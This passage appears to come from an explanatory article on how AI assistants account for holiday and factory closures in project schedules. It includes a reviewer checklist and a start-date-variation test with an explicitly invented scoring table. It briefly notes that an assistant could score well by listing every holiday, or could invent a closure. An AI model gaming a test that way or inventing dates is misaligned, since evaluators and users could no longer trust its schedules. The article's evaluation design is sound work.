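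Websites can agree on a wrong date because they may share a source or an old estimate. HolidayDB and PublicHolidays.cn both gave 11 February as the end of the 2027 break, but the State Council chose 13 February. An assistant should prefer dates from the body that sets them, such as a government for public holidays or the factory for its own shutdown.

Some disagreements about holiday dates reflect real differences between countries. *Lunar New Year*, a page from the City of Wilsonville, Oregon, gives the 2027 date as 7 February, a day later than in China. The new moon that month comes a few minutes before midnight in Beijing. South Korea is an hour ahead, so the new year does begin on the 7th there.

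Search may also make an assistant less likely to ask about what it didn't find. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports that giving models retrieved text made their answers more accurate, but also made the models less likely to ask a clarifying question or say they needed more information, whether or not the question was ambiguous. An assistant that has just read the official holiday notice may be less likely to ask when the factory itself closes, so builders should separately prompt it to ask.

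### A checklist for reviewers

Someone who receives a finished plan can check it in this order. The later checks depend on the earlier ones, so a plan without a start date should go back to its author straight away.

1. **Start date.** Durations such as "weeks 1–3" with no dates mean that nobody has checked the plan against a calendar.
2. **Outside parties.** Look for steps such as "obtain approval" that don't name anyone, or a supplier with no location.
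3. **Separate calendars.** If every task stops on the same holidays, the planner has probably used one calendar for all parties. Even neighbours can differ. In 2027, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong's 2027 public holidays revealed*, Hong Kong takes the fourth day of Lunar New Year off because the second is a Sunday. Offices there can reopen on Wednesday 10 February, while the official break in mainland China lasts until Saturday.
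4. **Sources of dates.** A weekday that doesn't match its date often means that the date comes from another year. A holiday with no source needs looking up again.
5. **Private closures.** A plan that lists only public holidays probably omits factory shutdowns, purchasing cut-offs and staff leave.
6. **Warnings and dates.** Check whether the plan mentions a closure in a note but still schedules work during it.
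7. **The count.** Recount the task nearest to a long closure by hand, since an error of one day matters most there.
8. **A different start.** Ask for the same plan a week earlier or later. A finish date that never changes when the start does is a bad sign, and so is one that always moves by exactly a week, even across a closure. For the pump order, bringing the start forward from 18 to 11 January should move the finish from 31 March to 26 February.
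9. **The buffer.** If the plan has a single allowance for "holidays and delays", the planner may have guessed at dates that someone could have looked up.

The eighth check takes very little time with an assistant. It can expose errors that are hard to see in a single plan, such as a list of holidays that the assistant wrote but never used.

### Testing assistants with different start dates

An evaluator can use the same idea to build the direct test that still seems to be missing from the research. The evaluator writes a request that doesn't mention holidays, then makes several copies that differ only in the start date or the country. A calendar program calculates the correct finish date for each copy. The evaluator then scores whether the assistant names the relevant closure without being asked, whether its finish date moves by the right amount, and how many irrelevant holidays it raises.

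To score the movement, let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be the assistant's finish dates for two copies, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ the correct ones. The error is

|(*F*₂ − *F*₁) − (*T*₂ − *T*₁)|

in days. Comparing movements helps to separate holiday errors from other mistakes. For example, an assistant that starts every count a day late will usually be a day late in both copies, and the two errors cancel. Because two wrong dates can also move by the right amount, the evaluator should record the error in each finish date as well.

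This example and its answers are invented to show the scoring. An office that follows its country's official calendar needs ten working days to check an application and counts the start date as day one. Movements are measured from the first request.

| Office and start date | Correct finish | Assistant's finish | Closure named? | Correct movement | Assistant's movement | Irrelevant holidays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
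| Shanghai, 11 January 2027 | 22 January | 22 January | Not needed | – | – | 0 |
| Shanghai, 25 January 2027 | 4 February | 5 February | No | 13 days | 14 days | 0 |
| Shanghai, 1 February 2027 | 19 February | 12 February | Yes | 28 days | 21 days | 0 |
| London, 1 February 2027 | 12 February | 12 February | Not needed | 21 days | 21 days | 2 |

In the third row, the assistant mentions Lunar New Year but gives the same finish date as for London, so the warning did not affect the calculation. A test that only checked for the holiday's name would have given this answer full marks. The last column is needed because an assistant could also get full marks for naming closures by listing every holiday it knows.

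The second row tests a near miss, in which the office finishes on the last day before the break. If the work started one day later, the finish would move to Sunday 14 February. The assistant is off by only one day, but it doesn't mention the holiday, which is a serious omission.

Official calendars suit this first set because an assistant can find the right dates. A second set should involve a factory whose closure isn't public. *When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces AskBench, whose design would work well here. In AskBench, another model plays the user and reveals a hidden detail only when the assistant asks for it. That model also judges whether each reply is a question or a final answer, and grades the final answer against a list of required points. In some requests, the simulated user should not know the factory's dates, to test whether the assistant admits the uncertainty or invents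 a closure.

The evaluator has to control which date the assistant sees. According to a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, the company adds a date to prompts, and this breaks evaluations. If a request is set in December 2026 but the platform adds a date in 2028, the assistant gets two conflicting dates for "today", and its errors may have nothing to do with holidays.

The test also needs enough requests to tell assistants apart. If an assistant mentions the closure in half of 200 independent requests, the 95 percent margin of error is about seven percentage points. Versions of the same request aren't fully independent, so 200 versions of the Shanghai example would give less evidence than requests for 200 different plans.

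### Which closures are worth mentioning

Holiday warnings can clutter an answer. An assistant that lists every public holiday in China, Germany and England will hide the factory's closure among dates that don't matter, and users may learn to skip the warnings. Someone who wants only a rough idea of how long a pump housing takes may not want any holiday warnings.

This is a good argument against long lists, but it doesn't justify leaving out a closure that adds 26 days. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave, rejects answers that hedge everything. It also says that Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one a user asked about. A closure that makes the finish date wrong is similar, because the user hasn't asked about it but would want to know.

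A reasonable rule is to mention a closure only if it changes the finish date or a decision. The assistant can check for a change in the finish date by calculating the plan with and without the closure. Qingming, a Chinese holiday that runs from 3 to 5 April in 2027, does not affect the pump order, because the factory finishes in February.

The second part covers near misses. If production starts on 11 January, the factory finishes the day before its closure begins, and the closure doesn't change the finish date. But losing one day at the factory would move acceptance from 26 February to 23 March. The user should know this, because it might persuade them to start a few days earlier. Adding a day to each task in turn, as described earlier, will reveal such cases.

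The warning can be short: "The factory is closed from 30 January to 21 February, so this plan finishes on 31 March. Starting a week earlier would move the finish to 26 February." The full table of closures can go at the end for anyone who wants to check it.

### When to confirm with the outside party

The assistant should tell the user to confirm a date with the outside party when that party sets its own timetable and an error could change a decision. The pump company should therefore write to Ningbo before it promises the customer anything. Confirmation matters even more before the user pays a deposit or signs a contract with a penalty for late delivery.

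Until the factory replies, the assistant can give two finish dates and the assumption behind each. The pump order finishes on 4 March if the factory keeps to the official break, and on 31 March if it closes for three weeks from 30 January. The deadline falls between these dates, so the user can see why it is worth emailing the factory.

A general reminder to "check all dates with your suppliers" is much less useful, because the user still doesn't know which supplier to ask first or what to ask. It also doesn't distinguish a one-day closure in Berlin from a three-week one in Ningbo. The official list is probably good enough for the laboratory while the plan has a few days to spare. But if the company starts on 14 January, any extra closure in Berlin would make it miss the deadline, so the laboratory's dates need confirming too.
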